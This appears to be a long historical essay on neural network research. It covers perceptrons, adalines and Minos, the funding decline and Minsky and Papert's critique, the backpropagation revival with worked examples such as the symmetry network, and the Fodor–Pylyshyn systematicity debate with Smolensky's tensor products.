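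Meanwhile, engineers were using LMS successfully in other fields. Widrow's group used an adaline without its threshold to control an antenna, which learned to be less sensitive in the direction of a jamming signal. Engineers at Bell Laboratories used similar adaptive filters to correct distortion on telephone lines, and eventually even cheap modems contained one. Widrow said of the antennas, "It worked unequivocally, you can prove it mathematically."

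Widrow dated the switch by Hoff's departure for Intel, which he put at about 1965 or 1966. Intel was founded in 1968, so he must have misremembered something, but his group's 1967 paper on adaptive antennas suggests that he was roughly right about when the switch happened.

### The Stanford Research Institute

The SRI project began when Rosenblatt visited in about 1959, looking for people who could make a better adjustable weight. Charles Rosen and A. E. Brain took up the problem. The Office of Naval Research (ONR) gave them a small grant, and then in 1960 the US Army gave them a larger contract. Their machine, Minos, had 6,600 adjustable weights, more than any other early neural network machine. Its second layer was a fixed majority vote, as in the madaline.

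The results were not very encouraging. In one test, Minos had to sort 75 slides of military map symbols into 15 categories. After 75 passes through the slides, it was still making about five errors per pass when a projector fault ended the training. The group measured these errors on the training slides, so Minos would probably have done worse on new ones.

Nils Nilsson, who worked on the theory, wrote in 1965 that nobody knew an efficient way to train both layers at once. Rosen called this problem "most critical". He also said that research money was running out and that each small advance was getting harder. Nilsson still expected neural networks to be useful one day, but thought the group had gone about as far as it could.

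Symbolic AI was also becoming more attractive. Larry Roberts, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, had written a program that turned pictures of blocks into line drawings and compared them with stored descriptions of shapes. The program impressed the SRI researchers who worked on pattern recognition. They hired Bertram Raphael, a former student of Minsky's, to teach them LISP, the main programming language of symbolic AI. Nilsson recalled that learning it "started to be more interesting than neural networks".

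Their next project was Shakey, a mobile robot that used an internal model of its surroundings to plan its way around large blocks. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded it. Rosen said that selling the project to ARPA took one and a half to two years, and that some of the people they had to persuade disliked perceptrons. The group's past work on perceptrons evidently counted against it, but Rosen did not say whether these people thought perceptrons explained nothing or thought they did not work.

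Researchers complained in the 1960s that they had no general way to train networks with several layers. Hindsight may have exaggerated the importance of this problem in Olazaran's American interviews, which he did in 1989, when a method for training such networks had recently become famous. In a 1961 review for engineers, J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or to show the limits of single-layer machines and warned that the share of functions they can compute becomes "vanishingly small" as the number of inputs grows. A single threshold unit can compute 14 of the 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two inputs, but only 1,882 of the 65,536 functions of four. Hawkins thought adding layers was the most attractive solution, but noted that nobody had found a general way to train them.

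### Rosenblatt's money

Rosenblatt worked on perceptrons until he died in a boating accident in July 1971. His last perceptron was Tobermory, named after the talking cat in a story by Saki. He wanted it to see, hear and speak, so that it could notice a mouse running across the room and say what it was. He also experimented on the transfer of memories between rats and worked on detecting planets around other stars. But he never got the money for the large machines he wanted to build.

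Marvin Denicoff, an ONR official at the time, said ONR could offer $40,000 or $50,000, while ARPA could provide hundreds of thousands or even millions. The historian James Fleck estimated that ARPA supplied about 75% of American AI funding in the ten years from 1964. ARPA preferred to concentrate its resources in a few centres, which also gave their researchers much better access to computers. The SRI group did not get a computer for simulations until 1964.

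Denicoff said that Rosenblatt failed to get money from ARPA or the National Science Foundation, and that "he wasn't offering a large pay-off" in applications. Denicoff saw Rosenblatt's work as more like traditional science. This objection, that the work offered too little practical use, is almost the reverse of the charge that neural networks explain nothing.

Marshall Yovits, who had overseen Rosenblatt's funding at ONR, gave a different reason. He recalled a general feeling that the perceptron had worked in a simple way but had no real future, and he thought a large machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the day. He also said that Rosenblatt's involvement in a peace movement during the Korean War kept him from ever getting a security clearance, though ONR managed to work with him anyway.

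Richard O'Brien, the head of biological sciences at Cornell, gave a different account at a tribute to Rosenblatt in 1971. He said Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year in grants until the Mansfield amendment, when the money "melted like summer snow". This amendment to the Pentagon's budget for 1970 required military research to be directly relevant to a military need.

O'Brien's figure is hard to reconcile with Denicoff's. O'Brien may have been counting grants for the work on rats, or remembering better years. The amendment came too late to explain why Rosenblatt could not build a large perceptron in the mid-1960s, though it may explain why he had so little money left at the end. Denicoff was sure that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared. The pressure for practical results also affected work outside neural networks, including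 Shakey, which lost its funding in the 1970s.

### Who or what was to blame

Minsky once credited *Perceptrons* with ending the research. In 1981 he told the writer Jeremy Bernstein that there had been several thousand papers on perceptrons before 1969, "but our book put a stop to those". He thought the book had been too good, because he and Papert had proved all the easy conjectures and left nothing for students to do. But explaining perceptrons this thoroughly could have ended research only on the simple machines the theorems covered, since there was plenty left to discover about multilayer networks.

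Minsky's later interview with Olazaran also undermines this account. He said that by the mid-1960s, when SRI hired Raphael, "the perceptron project was really dead". If so, a book published in 1969 did not end it.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen made a more serious charge in his 1990 textbook. He wrote that Minsky and Papert had set out to discredit neural network research and divert its funding to AI, through personal persuasion and by circulating an early manuscript of their book. *A Revisionist History of Connectionism* (Berkeley, 1997) cites the textbook as an example of the standard history.

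There is good evidence that people at MIT had a motive to lobby against funding for perceptrons. Papert admitted in *One AI or Many?* (1988) that there was "some hostility in the energy behind the research", and that part of the drive came from seeing money and effort "dissipated" on misleading attempts to put networks to practical use. Yovits complained that many people at MIT disparaged both Rosenblatt's work and ONR's support for it. But this is not evidence that anyone at MIT persuaded an agency to refuse a grant. Yovits and Denicoff did not mention such lobbying when they explained to Olazaran why Rosenblatt got no more money.

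Widrow had already stopped his neural network research by the time the book came out, and he considered its theorems "pretty much irrelevant" to the more complicated machines his group had studied.

The published book came too late to have driven out Widrow or the SRI group, but Minsky and Papert could still have had some influence, because their criticisms had been circulating for years. Minsky and Rosenblatt had argued at conferences since the late 1950s. In a 1961 survey of AI, Minsky wrote that perceptrons could probably never recognise the class of figures with two separate parts. He and Papert began their joint work in about 1963 and published some of it in 1967. Minsky was also an occasional consultant to SRI, and Rosen remembered that he "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". The early researchers Olazaran interviewed confirmed that these arguments were having an effect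 by the mid-1960s.

It is hard to say how much Minsky's criticism affected perceptron research, because Rosenblatt and Hawkins had both published the main limitations by 1962, and anyone who built a perceptron would have run into them without reading Minsky.

Olazaran thinks that *Perceptrons* helped end a controversy that symbolic AI was already winning. By about 1965, symbolic AI had ARPA funding, the best computers and several successful programs. The theorems applied only to single-layer machines, but people took them to apply to neural networks in general, and hardly anyone still had the resources to contest this. In a later article, Olazaran argued that this reading of the debate resulted from the rise of symbolic AI and its need for legitimacy.

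*Computers and Thought* (1963), the leading collection of early AI papers, left out neural networks because its editors, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, considered progress there "barely discernible". In 1976 Newell and Simon counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for the symbolic approach, but by then that absence was partly a result of the approach's success in attracting money and researchers.

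Olazaran's account explains well how a narrow result came to be read so broadly, but it is less convincing on why neural network researchers could not reply. Olazaran says Rosenblatt was not powerful enough and had too few allies. But a practical way of training several layers would have been a powerful reply, and it would probably have attracted allies. Widrow's group worked hard to find one and failed, and we don't need a sociological account of the controversy to explain that failure.

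Berkeley puts more weight on the symbolic programs themselves. Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, for example, solved algebra problems written in a restricted form of English, and neural network researchers had nothing as impressive. He also argues that the hostility between the two camps is mostly a later invention. Minsky had built a learning machine out of artificial neurons in 1951, and he published a proof about neural networks as late as 1972. Berkeley's argument usefully corrects the image of Minsky as a lifelong enemy of networks, but it does not fit well with what Rosen and Yovits remembered, or with Papert's own admission.

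### The researchers of the 1970s

Some researchers kept working on neural networks, mostly outside AI. James Anderson in the United States and Teuvo Kohonen in Finland both published work in 1972 on associative memory, in which one pattern cues the recall of another. The simplest version needs no hidden units. The weight from each input to each output is the product of their values, summed over all the stored pairs.

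For instance, suppose a network with two inputs stores the number 3 under the cue (1, 1) and the number 5 under the cue (1, −1). The weights are 3 + 5 = 8 and 3 − 5 = −2. The first cue then gives 8 − 2 = 6 and the second gives 8 + 2 = 10, twice the stored numbers. Both weights contribute to both memories, which makes this a small example of the distributed storage that had interested Rosenblatt. Recall is exact here because the two cues are uncorrelated. If they overlapped, each memory would interfere with the other.

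Stephen Grossberg, a professor at MIT until 1975, studied networks that learn to sort their inputs without a trainer. He later accused Minsky and Papert of "intellectual indifference and political hostility" towards his work there. In Japan, the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built layered models of the visual system, and Shun-ichi Amari developed mathematical theories of learning in networks. In Europe, Christoph von der Malsburg and David Willshaw modelled how connections between nerve cells organise themselves into maps.

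According to Olazaran, neural network research retreated from AI into neuroscience and psychology in the 1970s, and the retreat was more severe in the United States than in Europe. In his 1973 review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, James Lighthill gave computer models of the nervous system as much attention as symbolic AI.

The objection that neural networks offer no explanatory insight seems not to have been the main reason for the decline. Psychologists and neuroscientists have the most reason to reject a model that explains nothing about minds or brains, yet research on neural networks survived best among them. Marr was an exception, who gave up his network theories partly because he found them unsatisfying as explanations.

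### Whether the objection affected the decline

People raised the objection at the time or soon afterwards. Leon Harmon, an early computer engineer, was annoyed to find a perceptron displayed at the Smithsonian beside one of von Neumann's computers, and he doubted that anyone would learn much about the brain from electronic hardware. His doubt was the cognitive version of the objection, but there is no sign that it affected anyone's funding.

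In his introduction to *Semantic Information Processing*, a 1968 collection of work in symbolic AI, Minsky wrote that he and his colleagues had agreed to set aside the problem of how machines acquire knowledge until they better understood how to represent and use it. This resembles the task version of the objection, because a system that learns everything for itself might succeed without teaching researchers how to represent knowledge. It also shows what an influential group chose to study. But Minsky gave a reason based on capability in the same passage, writing that symbolic programs solved much harder problems than self-organising systems did.

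For the groups that left, the evidence points mostly to other causes. Widrow and the SRI researchers talked about a training problem they could not solve and about work that was going better elsewhere. Widrow clearly liked being able to prove that his antennas worked, so the lack of a theory may have influenced his decision, but he had spent years on multilayer networks without one. ARPA also seems unlikely to have turned Rosenblatt down mainly for lack of a theory, since it generously funded symbolic programs that, as Marr complained, often had no theory either.

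Much less evidence exists about people who might have entered the field but did not. Peter Hart, who joined the SRI group in 1966, recalled that by the late 1960s people no longer considered neural networks the most promising approach, and that the approach had "intellectually run out of esteem". This could mean that the machines had disappointed people or that people no longer expected to learn anything from them, but Hart did not say which.

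## The revival of the 1980s and its critics in AI

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published their work on backpropagation twice, briefly in *Nature* and at length in Rumelhart and McClelland's *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a two-volume collection that became the handbook of the new connectionism. They meant the work partly as a reply to the "sterile" judgment in *Perceptrons*, and wrote that they had "answered Minsky and Papert's challenge" (quoted in Olazaran).

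Backpropagation was an odd answer because it did not guarantee a solution. Each setting of a network's weights produces some total error, which can be pictured as the height of a point in a landscape. Backpropagation works out which way is downhill, and the network takes a small step in that direction. For Widrow's single-layer rule, the landscape is a bowl, so going downhill leads to the lowest point. With hidden units, it can have other hollows, called local minima, where a network gets stuck on a wrong answer. Rumelhart and his colleagues could not rule these out, but they reported that the hollows hardly mattered in their simulations and that the method found a solution "in virtually every case". Their cases included exclusive-or, four-input parity and symmetry, which are tiny tasks that a single threshold unit cannot do.

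### The symmetry network

The symmetry network has six inputs, two hidden units and one output unit, which should turn on if the six digits read the same backwards. A single threshold unit can't solve even the two-digit version, because testing whether two digits are equal is exclusive-or with the answers reversed. Rumelhart and his colleagues started with small random weights and trained the network on all 64 patterns. After 1,425 sweeps through the patterns, it had learned the task using an arrangement of weights that nobody had planned.

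Scaled to whole numbers, one hidden unit's weights are 1, 2, 4, −4, −2 and −1, though it does not matter which pair of positions gets which size. The unit's weighted sum is therefore

(x₁ − x₆) + 2(x₂ − x₅) + 4(x₃ − x₄)

Each bracket is 0 if the two digits match and 1 or −1 if they differ. A palindrome makes all three brackets 0, so the sum is 0. No other pattern gives 0, because the smaller mismatches can never cancel the largest one (4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1). In effect, the unit compares the two halves of the pattern as binary numbers. With other sets of weights, the sum can also be 0 for a pattern that isn't a palindrome.

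| Pattern | Palindrome? | Sum with weights 1, 1, 1 | Sum with weights 1, 2, 3 | Sum with weights 1, 2, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 011110 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100010 | no | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 110100 | no | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 001000 | no | 1 | 3 | 4 |

One hidden unit has a threshold just above 0, so it turns on for positive sums but not for negative ones. The other has the same weights with the signs reversed, so it turns on for negative sums. The output unit stays on unless one of the hidden units turns it off. An online replication, *6-bit symmetry / palindrome detection*, describes the solution as "more elegant than the human designers anticipated".

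Rumelhart and his colleagues treated the network's way of testing for symmetry as something it had discovered. They were surprised to find that two hidden units are enough for patterns of any length. This is a good small counterexample to the task version of the objection, since people learned a method they had not thought of by reading the network's weights.

Minsky and Papert observed that the same ratio makes the weights grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and they were right about this solution. With n pairs of digits, the left half can take 2ⁿ forms, and each must produce a different sum, or some wrong pattern would balance. If the unit can only detect differences of at least 1, the weights on one side must add up to at least 2ⁿ − 1. For three pairs that is 7, the sum of 1, 2 and 4. For a 40-digit pattern it is over a million, and for a 100-digit pattern about 10¹⁵.

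But the weights grow only because the network has so few hidden units. A designer could instead give each pair of positions its own two hidden units, one that turns on if only the left digit is 1 and another that turns on if only the right digit is 1. The weights into them would all be 1 or −1, however long the pattern, and a 40-digit pattern would need 40 hidden units. So the 1:2:4 ratio does not show that symmetry is too hard for large networks, though it does show how little anyone could infer from a six-digit success, because nobody had a theory of whether training would find a solution at 40 digits, or which one.

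### The 1988 edition of *Perceptrons*

Minsky and Papert reissued their book in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue. In the prologue they said they had left the original text alone because little of significance had changed since 1969. In the epilogue they answered Rumelhart and his colleagues. Olazaran quotes their complaint that many connectionists had mistaken backpropagation for a new kind of learning, when it was "merely a particular way to compute a gradient". The learning itself was hill-climbing, which means repeatedly making whatever small change improves the result or, equivalently, reduces the error. They wrote that researchers had known since the early days of cybernetics that hill-climbing worked on easy problems but almost always became impractical on larger ones.

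They added that backpropagation was in one narrow sense weaker than Rosenblatt's rule, since it can miss a solution that exists. This is true but not a serious objection, because backpropagation was meant for tasks outside Rosenblatt's guarantee, in which a network has to learn its own detectors.

Minsky and Papert's better argument concerned four-input parity. Rumelhart and his colleagues had shown a network the 16 possible patterns 2,825 times each, or 45,200 presentations in all, before it got them right. Minsky and Papert said nobody could tell whether this was a good or bad result without knowing why the procedure needed so many. Exclusive-or had taken 558 sweeps through its patterns in a network of a different design. Nobody could derive either number, and two numbers are not enough to predict what would happen with six or sixty inputs.

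The standard for efficient learning had also loosened. Minsky told Olazaran in an interview that learning "efficiently" had meant a few thousand trials in the 1960s, whereas by the late 1980s a million was "not so bad". By the old standard, the networks would have learned exclusive-or efficiently but not four-input parity. Minsky still held that nobody knew whether the new networks could solve any difficult problem.

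The epilogue also flatly predicted that multilayer networks would be no better than perceptrons at recognising connectedness. For networks with enough layers, this is wrong in principle. A network could have a unit for every pair of squares in a picture, which at first turns on only if both squares are black and are either neighbours or the same square. In each later round, a pair's unit turns on if some third square links the two. Each round doubles the length of the paths the network can follow, so 14 rounds are enough for a grid of 100 by 100. However, checking every possible third square would take about a trillion units per round, so the design is hardly practical, and training might not find suitable weights even though they exist.

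### Papert's theory of tasks

Papert made the case for a general audience in his 1988 essay. He named the exclusive-or network Exor and counted each presentation of a pattern separately, which made 2,232 repetitions. He asked whether one should be more impressed that Exor had learned at all or that it had learned "so slowly and laboriously", but he thought this was a poor question. He wanted to know which tasks such a machine would learn faster or more slowly, and whether a theory of tasks could explain why this one needed so many repetitions.

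Papert offered a fragment of such a theory. To compute exclusive-or (XOR), a network must learn to output 1 for both (1,0) and (0,1) using the same weights, and learning either case alone is much easier than learning both together. In *Perceptrons*, he and Minsky had proved that combining tasks can make them arbitrarily harder. For instance, joining two properties of order 1, the easiest kind, with "and" can produce a property of arbitrarily high order. Papert thought connectionists were assuming that their new networks avoided this difficulty until someone proved otherwise, and that they should assume the opposite.

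This turns the task version of the objection into a research programme. Papert objected that people stopped once a machine had learned the task, when they could have used its successes and failures to find out what made the task hard. He did not mind that the machine had learned without being told how.

Papert attributed the reception of the 1969 book to the culture of AI. More than half of the book, he said, consisted of "pro-perceptron" findings about surprising things the machines could do. But people in AI were looking for one mechanism that would account for all intelligence, and funders rewarded them for claiming generality. In such a culture, he wrote, "being understood can be a fate as bad as death", because a real understanding of what a mechanism can do also implies a good deal about what it cannot do.

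The explanation is convenient for Papert, who was partly responsible for how people read the book, but it fits an oddity in the history. The single-layer perceptron was among the best understood learning machines, and the theorems that explained it were what people cited against it. Nobody could prove much about multilayer networks, so nobody could produce a comparable list of things they could never do. If Papert was right, a lack of theory could protect a research programme as well as discredit it.

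Papert was harsher about the revival itself. He and Minsky suspected that it might rest on "quicksand", because the demonstrations were toy-sized and no analysis showed that performance would hold up at a realistic scale. He also rejected the usual explanation that faster computers had made the revival possible. He said the influential demonstrations all ran on small machines and "could have been done in 1970 with ease". This seems right for the symmetry network, whose training took 91,200 presentations at roughly a hundred arithmetic steps each. A good computer of 1970 would have finished that in minutes at most.

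Minsky did not entirely agree, and wrote two years later that networks had needed too much computation and memory for the 1960s. Both could be right if Papert meant the demonstrations and Minsky meant networks large enough to be useful. Papert preferred a cultural explanation for the revival, saying that people were turning away from hard-edged rationalism and that biology was the exciting science of the day. He offered no evidence that this led anyone to take up neural networks. A simpler explanation is that researchers now had a method for training hidden units, which Widrow's group had wanted for years.

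### Emergence and opacity

W. Daniel Hillis, who had designed a massively parallel computer called the Connection Machine, wrote in the same issue of *Daedalus* as Papert. He discussed the hope that intelligence would emerge from a large enough network of simple parts, without anyone having to work out how. Hillis found this hope attractive, but he pointed out that the idea of emergence alone gives no guidance on how to build such a system and no "insight into why it would work".

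Hillis wanted to find out by experiment what a builder would need to know. He was not siding with symbolic AI, though he said that the emergent system he could most easily imagine would implement symbolic thought rather than refute it. In the same year, the cognitive scientists Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used a similar idea to argue against connectionism as a theory of mind.

The part of Hillis's charge about explanation has held up better than the part about guidance. Network builders found guidance without a theory of emergence, mostly by trying things and keeping what worked, but they had much less success in explaining why their systems worked.

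Minsky (1990) gave the fullest statement of the opacity version of the objection in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, which *AI Magazine* reprinted in 1991. He thought the symbolic and connectionist camps had both made their systems too rigid, and he wanted machines that combined the two kinds. He considered opacity the "most serious" of the limitations of networks he discussed. He wrote that the knowledge in a network's numerical weights "is not accessible outside that net".

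Minsky was worried mainly about how the rest of the machine would use a network's knowledge, and less about whether people could read the weights. In his picture, a mind consists of many specialised parts that use one another, and one part cannot easily build on what another has learned if that knowledge is spread over thousands of numbers. He suspected that the problem was so hard that even brains had never solved it, and that some parts of the brain instead form rough models of other parts, based mostly on their outward behaviour.

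Minsky also argued that opacity would limit what networks could learn. If a system's knowledge has no separate parts, it is hard to trace a success to any particular piece of knowledge, and there are no pieces to combine into a new hypothesis. He therefore expected that uniform networks "should eventually start to fail when confronted with problems of larger scale", unless some opposing mechanism pushed them towards simpler, more localised knowledge.

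He hedged this by saying that, for all anyone knew, the scale at which such networks would fail was "quite large enough for our purposes". He thought people often have to decide by adding up evidence they cannot analyse, and that always avoiding opaque methods would be a mistake.

Minsky also found opacity in symbolic AI. Logicians often rewrite a statement in a standard form that suits a theorem-proving program. "At least two of A, B, C and D" then becomes a list of six pairs, and "at least three" becomes a list of four triples. The original statements are closely related, but the lists look quite different, and a program given only the lists has no access to the idea of counting that connects them. So Minsky blamed representations whose pieces mean nothing individually, whether they are logical formulas or weights.

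### How the predictions fared

The predictions about scaling turned out to be wrong. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, about ten billion times as many as the symmetry network, trained by gradient descent with backpropagation. It wrote fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, and its successors write working software. These models routinely handle the embedded phrases of natural language, which Minsky had said one could not expect networks in general to parse.

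Some of what Minsky asked for appeared in later designs. He had written that networks needed short-term memory to keep one step of a computation from disturbing another, and a language model can look back over the text it has already read and written. But his main prediction still fails, because a language model is largely one kind of layer repeated many times, and its knowledge is still very hard to read.

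The argument from opacity seems to have been mistaken about how credit can be assigned. Minsky assumed that a learner must have its knowledge in recognisable pieces before it can tell which of them helped. Backpropagation calculates the credit due to each weight, whether or not anyone can interpret that weight. A network can therefore keep improving even if its builders cannot say what it has learned. The networks may well have been opaque, as critics complained, but Minsky's conclusion that this limited their capability does not follow.

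The warning about hill-climbing failed for reasons that nobody understood well in 1988. A common explanation is that a local minimum has to be a low point in every direction at once, and with millions of weights some direction nearly always still leads down. In 2018 Simon Du and colleagues proved that gradient descent reaches zero training error in a network with one hidden layer, under mild conditions on the data, if the layer is wide enough. Minsky and Papert had allowed in 1969 that someone might discover roughly this kind of convergence theorem. But the 2018 theorem requires an extremely wide layer and covers only the training examples, so it does not help predict on which tasks a network will handle new cases well.

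The complaint about missing theory therefore lasted much longer than the predictions. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2020 that a language model's average error falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computing time increase. Builders could finally use smaller networks to forecast the average error of a larger one. But Kaplan and his colleagues had measured the curve rather than derived it, and average error does not show which abilities a larger model will have. In a foreword to the 2017 reissue of *Perceptrons*, the machine-learning researcher Léon Bottou suggested that whatever Minsky and Papert had understood was "probably missing" from deep learning research as well. He advised readers to listen to the two carefully before deciding whether their insights still applied.

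### Growth without a theory

None of this criticism stopped the revival. Olazaran traces its growth through the conferences. A meeting in Santa Barbara in 1985 had 60 participants, and one in Snowbird, Utah, the following April had 160, with the organisers turning others away. Widrow found that nobody at Snowbird recognised him, and he put up his hand and introduced himself when a speaker mentioned his similar work from 1963. In June 1987 the first large international conference, in San Diego, drew 1,500 people, and its successor in 1988 drew 2,200.

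Much of this growth came before the new edition of *Perceptrons* and Papert's essay, so it is weak evidence of how persuasive they were. But the field kept growing afterwards. By 1989 the International Neural Network Society, founded two years earlier, had 3,500 members. Minsky spoke at the 1988 conference. He opened by remarking that everybody seemed to think he was the devil, then repeated much of his criticism of backpropagation. Olazaran concludes that arguments which had seemed decisive in the late 1960s no longer did. The connectionists now had a training method and some striking demonstrations, such as NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English text.

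The clearest evidence about the missing-theory version of the charge comes from DARPA, formerly ARPA. In October 1987 it began a study of neural networks, directed by Widrow, that led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme. Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, called the decision to fund the work a gamble. The agency was betting that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones had shown only small results, and Fields admitted that "the theory of neural nets is not good enough to support that statement".

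DARPA, a major funder, openly acknowledged that neural networks lacked a theory and paid for the research anyway. The lack of theory may still have affected the amount. DARPA approved only $33 million over 28 months, although a journalist at *EE Times* attributed its caution to the $500 million it had spent on AI in the previous ten years. The programme aimed to compare networks with rival techniques, develop hardware for them, and improve the theory.

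## The systematicity argument, 1988–2026

Psychologists who took up neural networks wanted to explain how people think, whereas DARPA could gamble on networks without a theory because it wanted machines that worked. Other psychologists and philosophers soon told the psychologists using networks that they had not explained human thought.

### Broadbent and the level of implementation

In 1985 James McClelland and David Rumelhart published a model of human memory that spreads each memory over many connection weights. The British psychologist Donald Broadbent conceded that the brain probably stores memories in roughly this way, but he considered this a fact about physiology and assigned the model to Marr's level of implementation. He held that psychology deals with what the mind computes, and that a system with a separate place for each memory can compute anything that a distributed one can.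 Olazaran quotes his warning that larger claims might "damage the acceptance of the distributed theory at its proper level".

Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, replied that Broadbent had left out Marr's middle level, the algorithm, where most psychological theories belong. They gave the example of two sorting methods that produce the same list but take very different amounts of time. Sorting 1,000 names takes 499,500 comparisons if every pair is compared, but only about 10,000 with a good method. Psychologists measure how long people take and which problems they find hard, and these results can favour one algorithm over another. A network could therefore compete directly with existing theories of memory.

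Many of Rumelhart and McClelland's colleagues had a better version of the objection. They compared a network to a program in assembly language, the low-level code that a machine runs, and existing psychological theories to the same program in Pascal, which is much easier to read. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two versions of a program match exactly only when a compiler has translated one into the other, and that the brain was not produced this way from a psychological theory. They preferred a comparison with physics, in which Newton's mechanics is a useful approximation to quantum theory but fails in some situations.

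One of Rumelhart and McClelland's examples was John Morton's theory of word recognition, which gives each word a "logogen", a detector that collects evidence for that word. A theorist has to decide whether a word has one logogen or three. In a distributed network, the detector is only a tendency of many units to act together, so there can be the equivalent of half a logogen. This shows that a network can be a psychological theory in its own right. Whether it is a good one depends on the data, as they said.

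### Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument

Three years later, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn restated the implementation objection in a form that this reply does not answer. They counted as cognitive any level at which a system's states represent the world, not only Marr's top level, and asked whether the mind is a network at that level.

Their alternative was the classical theory, the psychological counterpart of symbolic AI. It holds that a thought resembles a sentence in an inner language, with parts like words, and that mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

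1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John, and this is too regular to be a coincidence.
2. The classical theory explains the regularity, because it holds that both thoughts consist of the same parts and that the same rules combine them.
3. A network's representations either have such parts and rules or lack them.
4. If they lack them, nothing about the network ties one thought to the other, so its systematicity would be an accident.
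5. If they have them, the network implements a classical system, and the classical theory supplies the explanation.
6. Connectionism therefore offers no rival explanation of systematicity, though networks may show how the brain carries out classical processes.

Philosophers often present the choice between lacking the structure and merely implementing it as a dilemma, as in *Systematicity redux*.

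Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the claim that thought is systematic by comparing native speakers with a tourist who has memorised a phrase book. The tourist might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that native speakers never have such gaps. They cited evidence from Steven Pinker that children never go through a stage of treating noun phrases differently as subjects and as objects. They were also "prepared to bet" that animals are systematic, so that nobody will find a creature that can learn to pick the picture with the square larger than the triangle but not the reverse. They saw the same pattern in reasoning, where nobody infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store" but fails to infer it from "John and Mary and Susan went to the store".

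The AI researcher Yorick Wilks doubted even this premise. He objected in 1990 that a creature that has encountered "Lions eat people" should not automatically accept "People eat lions" as a sentence, since people often balk at sentences with implausible content. But people can think a thought they find absurd, and Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument required only that ability.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's case against networks starts from the labels on the units. A modeller may label one unit "John loves the girl" and another "the girl loves John", but the labels have no effect on what the network does. Dividing the sentences into smaller pieces does not solve the problem by itself. Units for "John-as-lover" and "John-as-loved" are no more related to each other than either is to a unit for "has a handle". A set of active units also doesn't show which pieces belong together. If a network has units for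 John and Bill as agents, Mary and Sally as patients, loving, and hating, then "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" activates the same units as "John hates Mary and Bill loves Sally".

### Why systematic behaviour is not enough

Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that someone could build a systematic network. They noted that a connectionist could adopt a policy of including units for both of two related thoughts or for neither. They objected that this would stipulate systematicity without explaining "how nature contrives to produce only systematic minds". They wanted a mechanism that makes it impossible, or at least very unlikely, for a mind to be capable of one thought but not the other.

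*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) illustrates the difference with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. The easiest way to store the language is as a list, and a speaker who had the list would use the language perfectly. But if every speaker turned out to have exactly these four sentences, the list would not explain why. A theory with two names and a relation would, because those parts combine in exactly four ways.

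In *From Frege to ChatGPT*, Russin, Williams and colleagues (2024) recall an example by the philosopher Gareth Evans in which ten names and ten predicates make 100 sentences. One speaker might know the 20 words and how to combine them, while another might know 100 separate facts. A teacher can tell them apart by introducing an eleventh name in a single sentence, because only the first speaker will understand the new name with the other nine predicates. Behaviour with new words is therefore evidence about the mechanism, though it does not explain why all speakers have that mechanism.

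This is the cognitive version of the explanatory-insight objection, since a network could match people sentence for sentence and still leave their systematicity unexplained. Fodor and Pylyshyn also made the missing-theory complaint in a footnote. They said connectionists used a good deal of mathematics but had not used it to determine the limits of their networks, so nobody knew what the networks were good for in general. They thought much of AI had the same fault.

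### Smolensky's distributed constituents

Paul Smolensky, who had worked with Rumelhart and McClelland, accepted that networks are not automatically systematic. He set out to give them non-classical parts, and by 1990 he had developed a method called the tensor product. The method uses one pattern of numbers for each role in a sentence and another for each thing that can fill a role. The network puts a filler in a role by multiplying every number in the filler's pattern by every number in the role's pattern. It then adds the results to represent the whole sentence.

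Suppose the pattern for Mary is (1, 2) and the pattern for Paul is (3, 1). The role of lover is (1, 1) and the role of loved is (1, −1), so the verb needs no pattern of its own. Adding the two names without any roles gives (4, 3) whoever loves whom, which is the problem Fodor and Pylyshyn had raised. Four units are enough to keep the two sentences apart:

| Pattern | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
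| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mary as lover | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Paul as loved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| **Mary loves Paul** | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| Paul as lover | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Mary as loved | 1 | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| **Paul loves Mary** | 4 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

To find the lover in "Mary loves Paul", the network adds units 1 and 2 to get 2, and units 3 and 4 to get 4. The result, (2, 4), is twice the pattern for Mary. To find the person loved, it subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 and unit 4 from unit 3. This gives (6, 2), which is twice the pattern for Paul. The same operations work for the other sentence. Recovery is exact because the two role patterns are uncorrelated, like the cues in the associative memories of the 1970s.

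No unit here stands for Mary or for Paul, and each unit's activity mixes both. Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 that the patterns for Mary and Paul are therefore not real parts of the whole. Anyone who writes "Mary loves Paul" has to write "Mary", but the pattern (4, −2, 3, 1) does not contain the pattern for Mary as a separate item. They argued that only something present can cause anything, and that such parts therefore cannot explain how thinking proceeds.

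This seems too strict. A network with fixed weights of 1 and −1 can extract the lover from the four units and act on it, whoever the other person is, so the structure does affect what happens next. Their other point is harder to answer. Nothing about networks in general requires tensor products, and Smolensky chose them because they provide the structure that systematicity needs.

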